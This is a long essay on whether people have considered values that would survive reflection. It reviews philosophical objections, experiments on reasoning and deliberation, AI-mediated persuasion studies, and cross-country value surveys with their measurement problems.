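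How serious this problem is depends on why the order matters. Suppose Boris rates from 0 to 10 how much weight tradition should have against his daughter's choice. The historian argues for 10 and the woman for 0. If Boris remembers both essays and weighs them equally, he ends at 5 whichever he reads first.

Now suppose that he starts at 5 and that each essay moves him halfway from his current position to its own conclusion. If he reads the historian first, he moves to 7.5 and then to 3.75. If he reads the woman first, he moves to 2.5 and then to 6.25. Rereading won't help, because if he keeps alternating he will end up swinging between about 3.3 and 6.7. This Boris has no considered ideal on the matter, because he just agrees more with whichever essay he read last.

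In the original story, however, the first essay changed how he understood the second. He might then have two considered ideals, because he could settle at 8 or at 2, depending on which essay he read first, and stay there however often he reread them.

Carlsmith discusses a test that helps with some of these cases, which is to be suspicious of a process that would have persuaded someone whatever its content. The swinging Boris fails this test because the last essay he reads always persuades him, whatever its conclusion. But Carlsmith adds that many ordinary attachments have the same feature. If Boris had grown up in another town, he would have loved different prayers, yet few people would call his love of the ones he grew up with brainwashing.

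A defender of considered ideals can reply that a fully informed Boris would also know how the order of the essays affected his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that people seeking reflective equilibrium can take such psychological findings into account and compensate for the effects. If Boris learns that he would have reached the opposite view by reading the essays in the other order, he may go back, notice that he hurried through the second one, and settle on a single view. But he may find no mistake. The trustee can call his counterpart sentimental, and the counterpart can call the trustee overawed by history, even if neither has misread anything.

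Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique reflective equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect which views she reaches. How often this happens is an empirical question. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' answers about a runaway boxcar depended on the order in which they saw the cases, but the philosophers reflected only briefly on invented cases. Experiments with longer reflection are a better guide to what a year of reflection would do.

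### Could anyone be fully informed?

Boris might reach one answer instead of two if he knew exactly what each life was like rather than relying on essays, but in a 1994 paper Sobel doubted that anyone could know this. An adviser who has experienced many kisses can't find out what a particular person's first kiss would be like, because it would not be the adviser's first. Similarly, an adviser who lived through Boris's possible lives one after another would experience the last as someone who had already lived all the others.

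*Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of that paper, describes an alternative in which the adviser forgets each life before starting the next. This prevents memories of earlier lives from affecting how he experiences later ones, but it could leave him with verdicts from different points of view and no obvious way to combine them.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubted that a single adviser could fully appreciate very different lives. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could become both sorts would be so changeable that he might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

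Rosati also argued that people may not care what their adviser wants. Someone who lacks empathy and freely points out his friends' faults may not care that a more empathetic version of himself would stop. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* responds to her related worry that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. It counts personal ideals among those motivations. If Boris already wants to be a gentler father, the advice of a gentler Boris has some authority for him.

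Norlin's own reply is the most useful for a study of real people. He points out that Rosati's objections apply to theories that require a person to know everything about their options, not to theories that require only what the person is able to know. Boris can listen to his daughter, visit some mixed families and learn what usually happens to the children's faith, without having to live her life. Fumagalli (2025), in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, likewise holds that informed-preference theories have significant problems but are more plausible than their critics maintain.

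The more modest requirement leaves some indeterminacy, since two people could be about equally well informed yet know different things. One contributor to the online discussion of Sobel's paper thinks this is acceptable. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for that person.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005) would apply even if full information were possible. It targets theories on which a person's attitudes make things good or give her reasons to act. If her attitudes make things good for her, Enoch asks, why should anyone improve them before consulting them? People put new batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading made it three o'clock, there would be no reason to improve the watch.

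Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't really a desire for the thing as it is. For example, a careful ice-cream test has people cleanse their palates between flavours so that they respond to the actual flavours, even though no one thinks there is a right answer about their favourite apart from what they like. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

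Researchers who want to know where reflection would lead people don't have to settle this, because they needn't claim that considered ideals make anything good. But they do have to choose a procedure for reflection. We can check Enoch's watch against a better clock, but there is no agreed standard for checking a way of reflecting. Sobel's answer justifies correcting Boris's picture of his daughter's future, but it doesn't establish whether Boris should think in a calm mood or a passionate one, or how far he should trust principles over particular cases.

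We could let Boris choose the procedure himself. Carlsmith objects that people can be wrong about this too, for instance by preferring to fix their beliefs early and never hear anything that might upset them. We could instead ask whether Boris would endorse a procedure after going through it, but Carlsmith calls such self-ratification "too cheap". He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn her into an egoist. She regards the novel as brainwashing before she reads it, but would say afterwards that it had opened her eyes.

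Carlsmith concludes that none of his hypothetical selves can settle what he should value, and that he has to decide for himself which of them to trust. This needn't lead to the sceptic's conclusion because, as he grants, his idealised selves may disagree about a lot and still all reject some things, such as a life devoted to eating bricks. Similarly, if Boris blesses the marriage by one route and opposes it by another, but no route leads him to cut off his daughter, he has a considered ideal about how to treat her, but either none or more than one about whom she should marry.

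### Criteria that a study could apply

Researchers can check whether the conclusion a person reaches through reflection is informed and consistent, whether different ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusion, and whether the person endorses it afterwards. They can't test every way the person might reflect.

To count as informed, participants should know the main facts and have heard the best case for each side. Researchers can check this with a quiz and by asking them to explain the opposing argument in words its supporters would accept. The choice of facts can bias the result, so people on both sides should approve the materials.

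Participants are consistent if the principles they state fit their verdicts on particular cases, and if those verdicts stay the same when researchers reword the case or ask an equivalent question. Participants can easily become consistent by dropping whatever is inconvenient, so researchers should ask what participants gave up and whether they are comfortable with that.

To check different routes, researchers would give the arguments to randomly chosen groups in different orders. As with framing effects, the groups' totals can be similar even if the order would change individuals' answers in opposite directions, so some participants should go through the arguments again months later in the reverse order. The researchers would then have to allow for the ordinary instability of people's answers.

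Researchers should ask people whether they endorse a view after telling them how they reached it. A few weeks after people reach a conclusion, researchers could tell them if others who read the same material in a different order tended to reach a different one, and ask whether they stand by theirs. This can't be the only check, because Carlsmith's altruist would happily endorse her new egoism. It would help to also ask people whether they trust the procedure, both before they start and after they finish.

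Researchers should apply these criteria to each claim separately. Boris might meet all of them when he says that parents shouldn't cut off a child over a wedding, but fail the test of different routes when he says whether he would rather she married someone else.

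## What happens to values when people reflect

Few experiments come close to meeting all of those criteria, but many test part of the process. Researchers have asked people to write down their reasons, shown them their own contradictions, and had them debate strangers for a weekend. The results show how often people change their views when they think harder, but show less clearly whether the new views are better or whether people end up agreeing more.

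### Values without reasons

Most people agree at once that honesty matters but struggle to say why. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that values in general are truisms in this sense.

Ratings can show whether people agree, but it is harder to find out whether they lack arguments. Maio and Olson tested this indirectly by checking whether people changed their ratings after writing down their reasons. A woman who rates equality highly for reasons she worked out long ago should give the same rating afterward. If her rating comes mainly from a warm feeling, she may find only two weak reasons and rate equality differently.

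In Maio and Olson's first experiment, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed their ratings of those values. In the second, the researchers gave some participants supporting reasons beforehand. These participants' ratings remained stable, while the ratings of those who had to come up with their own reasons changed, as in the first experiment. In the third, the effect appeared in people with a range of personalities.

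The second experiment matters most because people often change their answers for no reason. If they had changed their ratings only because they were answering again, giving them reasons shouldn't have prevented the change. But the experiment also shows that the results depend heavily on what researchers provide. Someone who has just read several good arguments for equality may repeat them when asked for her own, and her rating may stay the same more because of what she read than because of her own thinking.

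In a Cardiff University thesis, Frost (2006) explains that people have so few reasons for their values because they rarely need any. Parents don't tell a child to be a little honest, and few adults meet anyone who argues against honesty. He adds that values still matter to people because of strong feelings and memories of having acted on them, such as the time someone owned up to a mistake at work and was glad she had.

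Values that people treat as truisms can still be easy to attack. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had people read a message arguing against equality. Those who had first prepared a defence, by writing arguments for equality or answering arguments against it, were less persuaded than those who had prepared nothing. In a second experiment, just reading reasons for and against equality also helped, but people who both read the reasons and worked on their own replies resisted the message best. People with a defence argued back more, which seems to be why they continued to rate equality as important.

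Two people could therefore give equality the same high score in a survey but very different scores after reading one page attacking it. The person whose score holds up hasn't necessarily reflected more, since someone who has rehearsed the arguments for one side may be harder to persuade without being any better informed.

Writing down reasons can also affect what people do. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001), people who thought about their reasons for valuing equality then treated members of another team more equally than people the researchers had only reminded of the value. A later paper, *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009), explains that this happened even though participants had substantial incentives to favour their own team. Thinking about reasons hadn't made equality more important to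 them. Having a concrete case in mind, such as affirmative action at work, seemed to help them act on it.

The choice of case mattered too. In the 2009 experiments, some participants thought about job discrimination against women and others about job discrimination against left-handed people. Almost everyone in a separate group of 20 students called both highly unacceptable. Yet participants who had thought about discrimination against women later divided points between the teams more equally than those who had thought about discrimination against left-handers. People can apparently hold a value sincerely and fail to notice that it applies to the situation in front of them. This is one reason to have people test their principles on many cases before treating the resulting values as considered.

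Much of this research comes from one circle of psychologists, so tests by others are especially useful. In *The Motivating Effects of Reasons, in a Pro-Environmental Behavior Context*, Korver (2025) asked 34 people to write reasons for or against environmental values and 38 to rate their feelings about them. Korver then invited everyone to volunteer for a litter-picking event that didn't exist. Those who had written reasons offered an average of 31 minutes, and the others offered 42. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. This was a small bachelor's project, and 50 of the 124 people who started the questionnaire never finished it, so it is weak evidence. It also tested only the effect on behaviour, so it doesn't show whether analysing reasons reliably changes people's ratings.

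### When thinking makes a choice worse

People who change a rating after more thought may not have improved it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who just tasted them. In a similar experiment on choosing college courses, analysing reasons also moved students away from expert opinion.

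Wilson accepted that people who disagree with an expert about jam aren't mistaken if they enjoy the jam, so he and his colleagues looked for a standard that came from the participants. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Every participant then chose a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

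Twenty of the 21 women who hadn't analysed their reasons took a painting, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned the women to ask whether they had hung the poster up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a combined scale where zero was the average, the women who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26.

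Wilson and colleagues think people find it hard to say why they like something, so they mention whatever is easiest to put into words. A woman may love a Monet poster but be able to say only that haystacks are boring. She then adopts the negative opinion this reason implies, but her old feeling returns after the poster has been on her wall for a few weeks.

Like the women who had taken a cat home, those who had analysed their reasons and still chosen a painting showed regret. They scored −0.10, compared with 0.23 for women who had chosen a painting without analysis, although they had liked their posters at least as much when they chose them. The groups are very small (only six of the women with regrets about a humorous poster could have contributed to that part of the result), so the difference may be chance. If it is real, analysing reasons may make people less satisfied with a choice even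 when it doesn't change what they choose.

It is hard to say how far this applies to values. Someone who is unsure about tradition can discuss it with other people for months, whereas the women in the poster study wrote for a few minutes about pictures they had just seen. But the same bias towards what is easy to say could affect an essay about religion, because it is easier to write that religion has caused wars than to describe the feeling of singing in the same church as one's grandmother. Researchers who ask for people's views right after the essay may record views that will have changed within a month.

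Knowledge of a subject seems to make people less likely to change their attitudes when they analyse their reasons. In earlier work that Wilson and colleagues describe, this kind of analysis changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not those of knowledgeable people. The reasons knowledgeable people thought of mostly agreed with each other and with what they already felt.

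Introspection doesn't always mislead. Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, found that people who had a chance to reflect on what they were like described themselves more as their friends did. The benefit depended on the kind of reflection and how long it lasted. Quick judgments may also be biased, so they are not necessarily a neutral starting point that reflection can only distort. Three studies in Van Berkel's University of Kansas thesis suggest that people who put little effort into thinking are more inclined to support hierarchy over equality, though a fourth, which tried to tire people out, found no significant difference.

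### Showing people their own contradictions

A researcher can point out that two of a person's answers conflict, without asking for reasons. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them returned and repeated the process.

Some of the choices were the same gamble described in two ways. For example, a plan might pay out only if two coins both land heads, or it might have a 25% chance of paying out. The odds are the same (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), so a student who takes the risk in one case should take it in the other. Among students who came to both sessions, 26% initially made inconsistent choices in a comparison of this kind. The researchers put both choices on one screen, asked whether it made sense to answer them differently,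 and let the student change either, both or neither.

Students revised their original choices 46.0% of the time when the choices were inconsistent. On the roughly half of screens that showed an already consistent pair, they made changes only 1.9% of the time. By the end of the second session, inconsistency had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%. Circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%.

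The 1.9% figure shows that students didn't make changes just because they had the chance. It is less useful against the worry that they were trying to please the researchers, which Benjamin and colleagues call the main limitation of such methods. A student who guessed that the researchers wanted consistency would produce the same pattern, fixing the inconsistent pairs and leaving the consistent ones alone. However, students were as inconsistent at the end as at the start on the principle about whether outcomes that could no longer happen should affect a choice, which suggests that they were thinking for themselves.

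In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and paid them in a way that rewarded honest answers. Participants then chose between gambles. When a choice broke a rule they had picked, the researchers pointed this out and let them change the choice or keep it. 60% of participants picked all six standard rules, while 64.5% picked none of the control rules offered alongside them, so most people weren't agreeing to everything. Nielsen and Rehbeck write in the published abstract that "many" people wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit. In their 2019 working paper, they write that a majority did.

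This comes closer to reflection because people correct themselves by a standard they have accepted, but the standard may still come from the researchers. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that the main methods in this field involve some "education" or "preaching", and that some people may break the rules deliberately because they think it reasonable.

People can also make their choices consistent and still disagree a great deal. For example, a bold investor and a timid one can each remove every contradiction from their choices without becoming any more alike. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the random error in students' choices fell by 70%, but they found no systematic change in how cautious students were on average, although that estimate is imprecise.

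This affects how we should read the spread of answers within a country. The variance of the answers, a measure of their spread, is roughly the variance of people's settled views plus the variance of their random errors. If both are 1, the total is 2. If reflection then removes 70% of the error variance, the total falls to 1.3, and people appear 35% less diverse by this measure even though nobody's settled view has changed. The gap between two countries' averages would hardly change, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average.

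Conflicts between values are harder to resolve than conflicts between two descriptions of a gamble. For *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel held two forums where members of the West German public considered their country's long-term energy policy. Participants judged each option as a whole. In a formal procedure, they also weighted various goals by importance, and a model combined these weights with experts' estimates of how well each option served each goal.

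For instance, a participant might give the environment a weight of 0.6 and low cost a weight of 0.4. If solar power scores 80 on the environment and 20 on low cost, it totals 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. A mixture of sources that scores 50 on the environment and 70 on low cost totals 58. If she prefers solar power anyway, she has to decide whether her weights are wrong, the model has left something out, or her first reaction was mistaken.

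The forums produced many such conflicts. Keeney and colleagues report that participants were eager to resolve them and did so, moving towards more moderate options. This looks much like the search for reflective equilibrium, but people who spend days together may also choose moderate options because those are the easiest to agree on.

### A weekend with people who disagree

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll to estimate what the public would think under better conditions. Researchers survey a random sample of people and invite them to an event lasting a day or more. Participants receive briefing materials that set out the case for each side, talk in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree. Then they take the survey again. In the best versions, a control group answers both surveys without attending, so researchers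 can subtract the effects of news events and ordinary instability in people's answers.

In September 2019, America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together near Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and three other issues, with a control group of more than 800. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues report that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to enter legally fell from about four in five to two in five. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from about three in five to one in five.

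These changes are much larger than most framing effects, and they followed days of discussion. They don't show that the two parties' ideals converged, because people can change their opinions about a policy while keeping the same values. A Democrat may have abandoned the bonds after learning what they would cost, while caring as much about poor children as before. A Republican may have met an undocumented immigrant's neighbour and realised that she had been wrong about what such immigrants are like.

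We should also be careful about treating moderation as a sign of good thinking. A group in 1850 that compromised between keeping slavery and abolishing it would have become more moderate, but hardly anyone today would call the result a considered ideal.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues followed up with participants about a year after the weekend in Dallas and found that their voting intentions and reported votes differed from those of the control group. They attribute this to participants becoming more engaged with politics because of the weekend. That is a lasting effect, but people can follow the news more closely and vote differently without keeping every opinion they formed while deliberating.

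Europolis brought 348 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union to Brussels in 2009 to discuss immigration and climate change through interpreters. During the weekend event, held just before the European Parliament elections, the share of participants who intended to vote for Green parties roughly doubled. This shows that deliberation across languages can change people's priorities, but an overall shift is not evidence that countries converged. If support for Green parties rose by 10 points among both Swedes and Greeks, the gap between them would stay the same.

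The most useful evidence on convergence comes from *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), in which Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues tracked opinions in small groups at 21 deliberative polls, across 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue. They found little sign that groups regularly became more uniform, moved towards an extreme, or adopted the views of their more privileged members. America in One Room is compatible with this, because the parties came together on proposals where they had started unusually far apart.

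Deliberation can also help people agree on what the choice between them is about. Christian List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) found in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* that after deliberating, more participants ranked the options as though they lay along a single line, for instance from least to most public spending. A participant may still want the same option as before, but she now sees the choice in the same terms as her opponents. The effect was larger on issues that had received less public attention, perhaps because people had already organised their thoughts about the others.

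### Philosophers after years of argument

If long reflection leads to agreement about ethics, we might expect to see some agreement among professional philosophers, who can spend a career reflecting. In 2020, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, and 1,785 people responded.

Respondents were split on the most general question, for which they could choose more than one answer. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results. About 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person would be like. On political philosophy, 44% favoured egalitarianism, 27% communitarianism and 13% libertarianism.

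They agreed more about particular cases. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. In the standard trolley case, 63% would divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and 13% would not. They were more divided about eating meat, with 48% accepting it and most of the rest favouring a vegetarian or vegan diet. So people can study ethics for decades and disagree about which theory is right, yet agree on many practical questions. A person's choice of theory may be a poor guide to how she would want the world to go.

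We can't infer much from either the agreement or the disagreement about what other people would think after equally long reflection. Only about 23% of those invited took part. The survey covered philosophers in English-speaking countries and those elsewhere who publish in English, so it is weak evidence about what someone trained in a Buddhist monastery or an Islamic seminary would think. People also choose philosophy partly because of what they already believe. In a 2009 version of the survey, about 15% of all respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The more likely explanation is that believers are drawn to the subject, though studying the arguments may have converted some of the specialists.

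The same could be true in ethics. Philosophers' strong support for abortion may reflect the politics of universities more than the strength of the arguments. Professional incentives may also exaggerate disagreement, because philosophers build reputations by defending positions that others reject. And philosophers' long training didn't make them immune to framing, so their remaining disagreements may not all come from reasoning.

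### Reflection and persuasion

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes a system that reads the opinions of a small group, drafts a statement for the whole group to endorse, and revises it after members criticise it. Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and many moved towards a shared position afterwards.

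That convergence could have come from understanding each other better, or from reading a fluent paragraph that made one position sound like common sense. The second explanation is plausible because AI systems can be very good at changing minds when someone sets them that task. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Giving money is better evidence of a changed mind than ticking a box, but Wilson's students also acted on their new opinions when they took the posters home.

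We can't distinguish reflection from persuasion by whether someone else caused the change, since good teachers change minds too. Being persuaded by information doesn't always count as reflection either, because the information may be false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people. The models persuaded mainly by filling their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A participant might have felt she was learning a lot while picking up several false beliefs.

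A better test is to vary which side the AI takes. Suppose 200 people are evenly divided about euthanasia. An AI tries to persuade half of them that it should be legal, and the other half that it should not. If 65% of the first group and 35% of the second end up in favour of legalising it, the difference of 30 percentage points is due to the side the researchers happened to assign. The researchers could then have an equally capable system argue the other side to each group, so that the groups differ only in the order of the arguments, as Boris's two routes did. If the gap closes, the discussion has probably helped people work out what they think.

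This test may matter more for value truisms than for controversial opinions. People who have argued about abortion for years have probably heard the main points on both sides, but someone who has never had to defend equality may have no reply to the first clever argument against it. In a study by Bernard and colleagues, participants resisted such an argument better when they had practised beforehand. An AI system could help people practise by making the strongest case against a value and then helping them answer it. It would have to help people equally well if they decided, after hearing the case, that they valued equality less.

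## When country differences in answers are differences in values

Few survey respondents have had to defend equality against counterarguments or have debated immigration at length, so a country's score is mostly an average of answers that people gave without much thought. Comparing scores can still show that people in two countries currently hold different values, even if they might think differently after reflection. But a gap can also come from differences in translation, in how people use a ten-point scale, or in what they are willing to tell an interviewer.

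### Forty questions in 76 countries

The broadest evidence that countries differ, and that the differences are growing, comes from Jackson and Medvedev's 2024 paper, *Worldwide divergence of values*. They used World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022. From the 1,011 questions in the survey's combined data file, they chose 40 that concerned values and had appeared in all seven waves.

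They converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers within each country, and calculated the standard deviation of those averages for each wave. If three countries average 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on a question in one wave and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in a later one, the standard deviation doubles. They also measured how far each country was from the world median. For example, Albania scored 0.57 on the importance of teaching children hard work when the median was 0.55, a distance of 0.02. Countries moved apart by both measures.

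Countries diverged most on seven questions, which were about homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience in children, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. Between the first and last waves, the standard deviation rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. By the most recent surveys, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan. Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average on homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

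The first wave covered far fewer countries than the later ones, so the increases since 1981 may partly reflect which countries joined. To check this, Jackson and Medvedev looked at 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries were further from the world median in both later decades than in the 1990s, but didn't move significantly further away between the 2000s and the 2010s.

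Treating these results as a direct measure of human diversity assumes that the answers reveal values, and it leaves out how much people in the same country disagree with each other. *World Value Drift*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the study, reads the results this way. It calls them "mildly good news for value diversity and drift", though it considers the diversity still far too low.

### Most of the variation lies within countries

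Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared how people rated broad values in three sets of surveys, the largest of which covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries. People nearly everywhere rated values related to autonomy, relationships and competence as important, and only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that is shared within cultures but differs between them. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, report that a person's country explains on average only 2% to 12% of the variation in such ratings.

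Suppose that 12% of the variance in tradition scores lies between countries and 88% lies within them. The standard deviation of the country averages is then √(0.12/0.88), or about 0.37, times the standard deviation among people in the same country. The averages of two countries picked at random would typically differ by about 0.4 within-country standard deviations. If scores in each country follow a bell curve, about 83% of the area under one country's curve would also lie under the other's.

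Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, calculated this overlap for every pair among 60 countries on 22 measures, including values, trust and moral attitudes. The average was 84%. The lowest was 6%, on questions about personal and sexual behaviour such as abortion and homosexuality, where Pakistanis averaged 1.63 on a ten-point scale and Dutch people 6.69. By the same bell-curve calculation, Nigerians' and Swedes' answers on divorce overlap by about a fifth.

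People in two countries can still lean the same way when their answers overlap little. India and Libya overlap by only 42% on trust in science, but the typical person in both countries trusts it. Hanel, Maio and Manstead therefore also calculated the gap between the middle respondents as a percentage of the whole scale. Of about 42,000 comparisons between groups, including age and income groups, 274 showed both an overlap below 50% and a gap of more than half the scale, and all 274 were between countries.

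The high average overlap is compatible with Jackson and Medvedev's findings because people can agree about broad values and disagree about particular practices. Across more than fifty countries, people rate caring for those close to them among the most important values and power among the least important, but people who share this ranking can still hold different views on abortion.

People can also agree on a broad value but disagree about what it requires. Hanel and colleagues mention that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. In their own research, 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain described situations in which particular values mattered, and the typical situations differed between countries. In a second study, 677 people could usually match behaviours to the right values, even when only people from another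 country had mentioned those behaviours. Participants understood the values in much the same way but thought of different examples.

Averages can also hide divisions within a country, so Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) recommend describing a country by how many of its people hold each set of priorities (*A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*).

### Random mistakes

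People's answers contain a good deal of randomness, as repeated questions show, but that randomness usually makes countries look more alike. Suppose everyone has a settled view on whether divorce can be justified, but 13.3% of answers are random mistakes in either direction. About 23% of people would then change their answer if asked again, the rate Jenke and King found in their surveys. Where 90% of people accept divorce, the survey will show 0.9 × 0.867 + 0.1 × 0.133 = 79%, and where 10% accept it, 0.1 × 0.867 + 0.9 × 0.133 = 21%. The gap shrinks from 80 points to about 59.

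If the error rate e is the same in both countries, it multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2e. As long as e is below 50%, errors can't create a gap where there is none or reverse a real one. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the shrunken gap but doesn't restore its true size.

Only 5% of Nigerians said they accept divorce, so no more than 5% of the Nigerian answers can be mistakes of this kind. With an error rate of 13.3%, the survey would show at least 13.3% acceptance even if no Nigerian accepted divorce.

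If error rates differ, two countries that agree can appear to disagree. Suppose 10% of people accept divorce in each of two countries, but the error rate is 5% in the first and 20% in the second, perhaps because interviewers there rush. The survey will show 14% and 26%. Both figures are still below half, and an error rate under 50% can't make a minority look like a majority, so careless answers can't explain why Nigeria and Sweden have majorities on opposite sides.

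Countries could also appear to diverge because interviewers made fewer mistakes over time. But to raise the standard deviation by 141%, the error rate would have to fall from about 29% to zero (1 − 2 × 0.29 is 0.42, and 1/0.42 is about 2.4). This estimate is rough because it treats the ratings as yes-or-no answers, but better interviewing is very unlikely to explain the whole increase on homosexuality.

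### How a two-point gap can be mostly bias

Systematic differences in how people answer are a greater threat than random ones because they don't cancel out in an average. Researchers usually describe them with this equation:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

A scale has measurement invariance when it relates to the underlying value in the same way in every group. The value here is how strongly a person holds what the question is meant to measure, such as personal freedom. To compare averages, researchers want the strict form of invariance, in which both the loading and the intercept are the same in every group. The loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one point, and the intercept is the average answer of someone whose value is zero.

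Suppose people rate divorce 6 on average in country A and 4 in country B, and the loading is 1 in both. If the intercept is 2.2 in A and 1.0 in B, the value people place on freedom averages 3.8 in A and 3.0 in B. Of the two-point gap in answers, 1.2 points come from the intercepts and only 0.8 from what people value. If the intercept in A were 3.5, the value placed on freedom there would average 2.5, and people in B would care more about freedom despite giving lower answers.

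Different loadings can also create a gap in average answers. If people in both countries average 3 on the underlying value and the question's intercept is 1 in both, their average answer will be 4 where the loading is 1 and 7 where it is 2.

Researchers can't observe an intercept directly, so they compare several questions about the same value. They check whether answers to the questions are correlated in each country, then whether the loadings match across countries, and finally whether the intercepts do. If country A scores 0.8 points higher than country B on three questions about freedom and 2 points higher on a fourth, the fourth question probably has a different intercept in each country.

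But a biased scale can pass this test. If something other than the value raised all four answers by 1.2 points, the answers would still be consistent with one another, and the analyst would attribute the whole rise to the value. The analyst can't use the test on a single question, such as the one about divorce, because there is nothing to compare it with.

### Why people with the same values answer differently

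A poor translation often affects one question at a time, so a test that compares questions has a fair chance of detecting it. Sommer and colleagues describe the detailed notes that translators of Schwartz's revised value scale worked from. One note explained that to "develop" one's own opinions meant to build them up independently. Some differences remained because most of the languages have no equivalent of the neutral "they". In French, "la personne" takes the pronoun "elle". Other problems have little to do with translation. In trial interviews in Germany, there were complaints that a statement about a strong state didn't make clear which state it meant.

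Habits of answering affect many questions at once. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, while others prefer the ends of a scale. GESIS recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their answers. This removes a tendency to give high ratings but not a preference for extremes, and it can also remove real differences. For example, someone who thinks all nineteen actions on the World Values Survey's card are never justifiable would get the same corrected scores as someone who thinks they always are.

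Rating habits can't explain the whole pattern, though. Australia and Pakistan moved apart on divorce, where Australia's average rose from 0.45 to 0.74 and Pakistan's only from 0.10 to 0.15. But they also moved apart on obedience, and the question about children has no rating scale. Respondents choose up to five qualities from a list.

People may also answer by comparing themselves with others in their country. A woman who keeps the main religious holidays may consider herself traditional if she lives in Stockholm but not if she lives in Lagos. Steven Heine and his colleagues called this the reference-group effect in 2002. They found that people who knew both Japan and North America described themselves differently depending on which population they were told to compare themselves with.

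If everyone compared themselves only with their compatriots, all countries would have about the same average, however much their values differed. Such comparisons are therefore more likely to hide differences between countries than to create them, and might explain why country accounts for so little of the variation in broad values. Fischer and Schwartz conclude that neither these comparisons nor response style explains their results. The comparisons should matter less for the question about divorce, since respondents rate an action rather than themselves.

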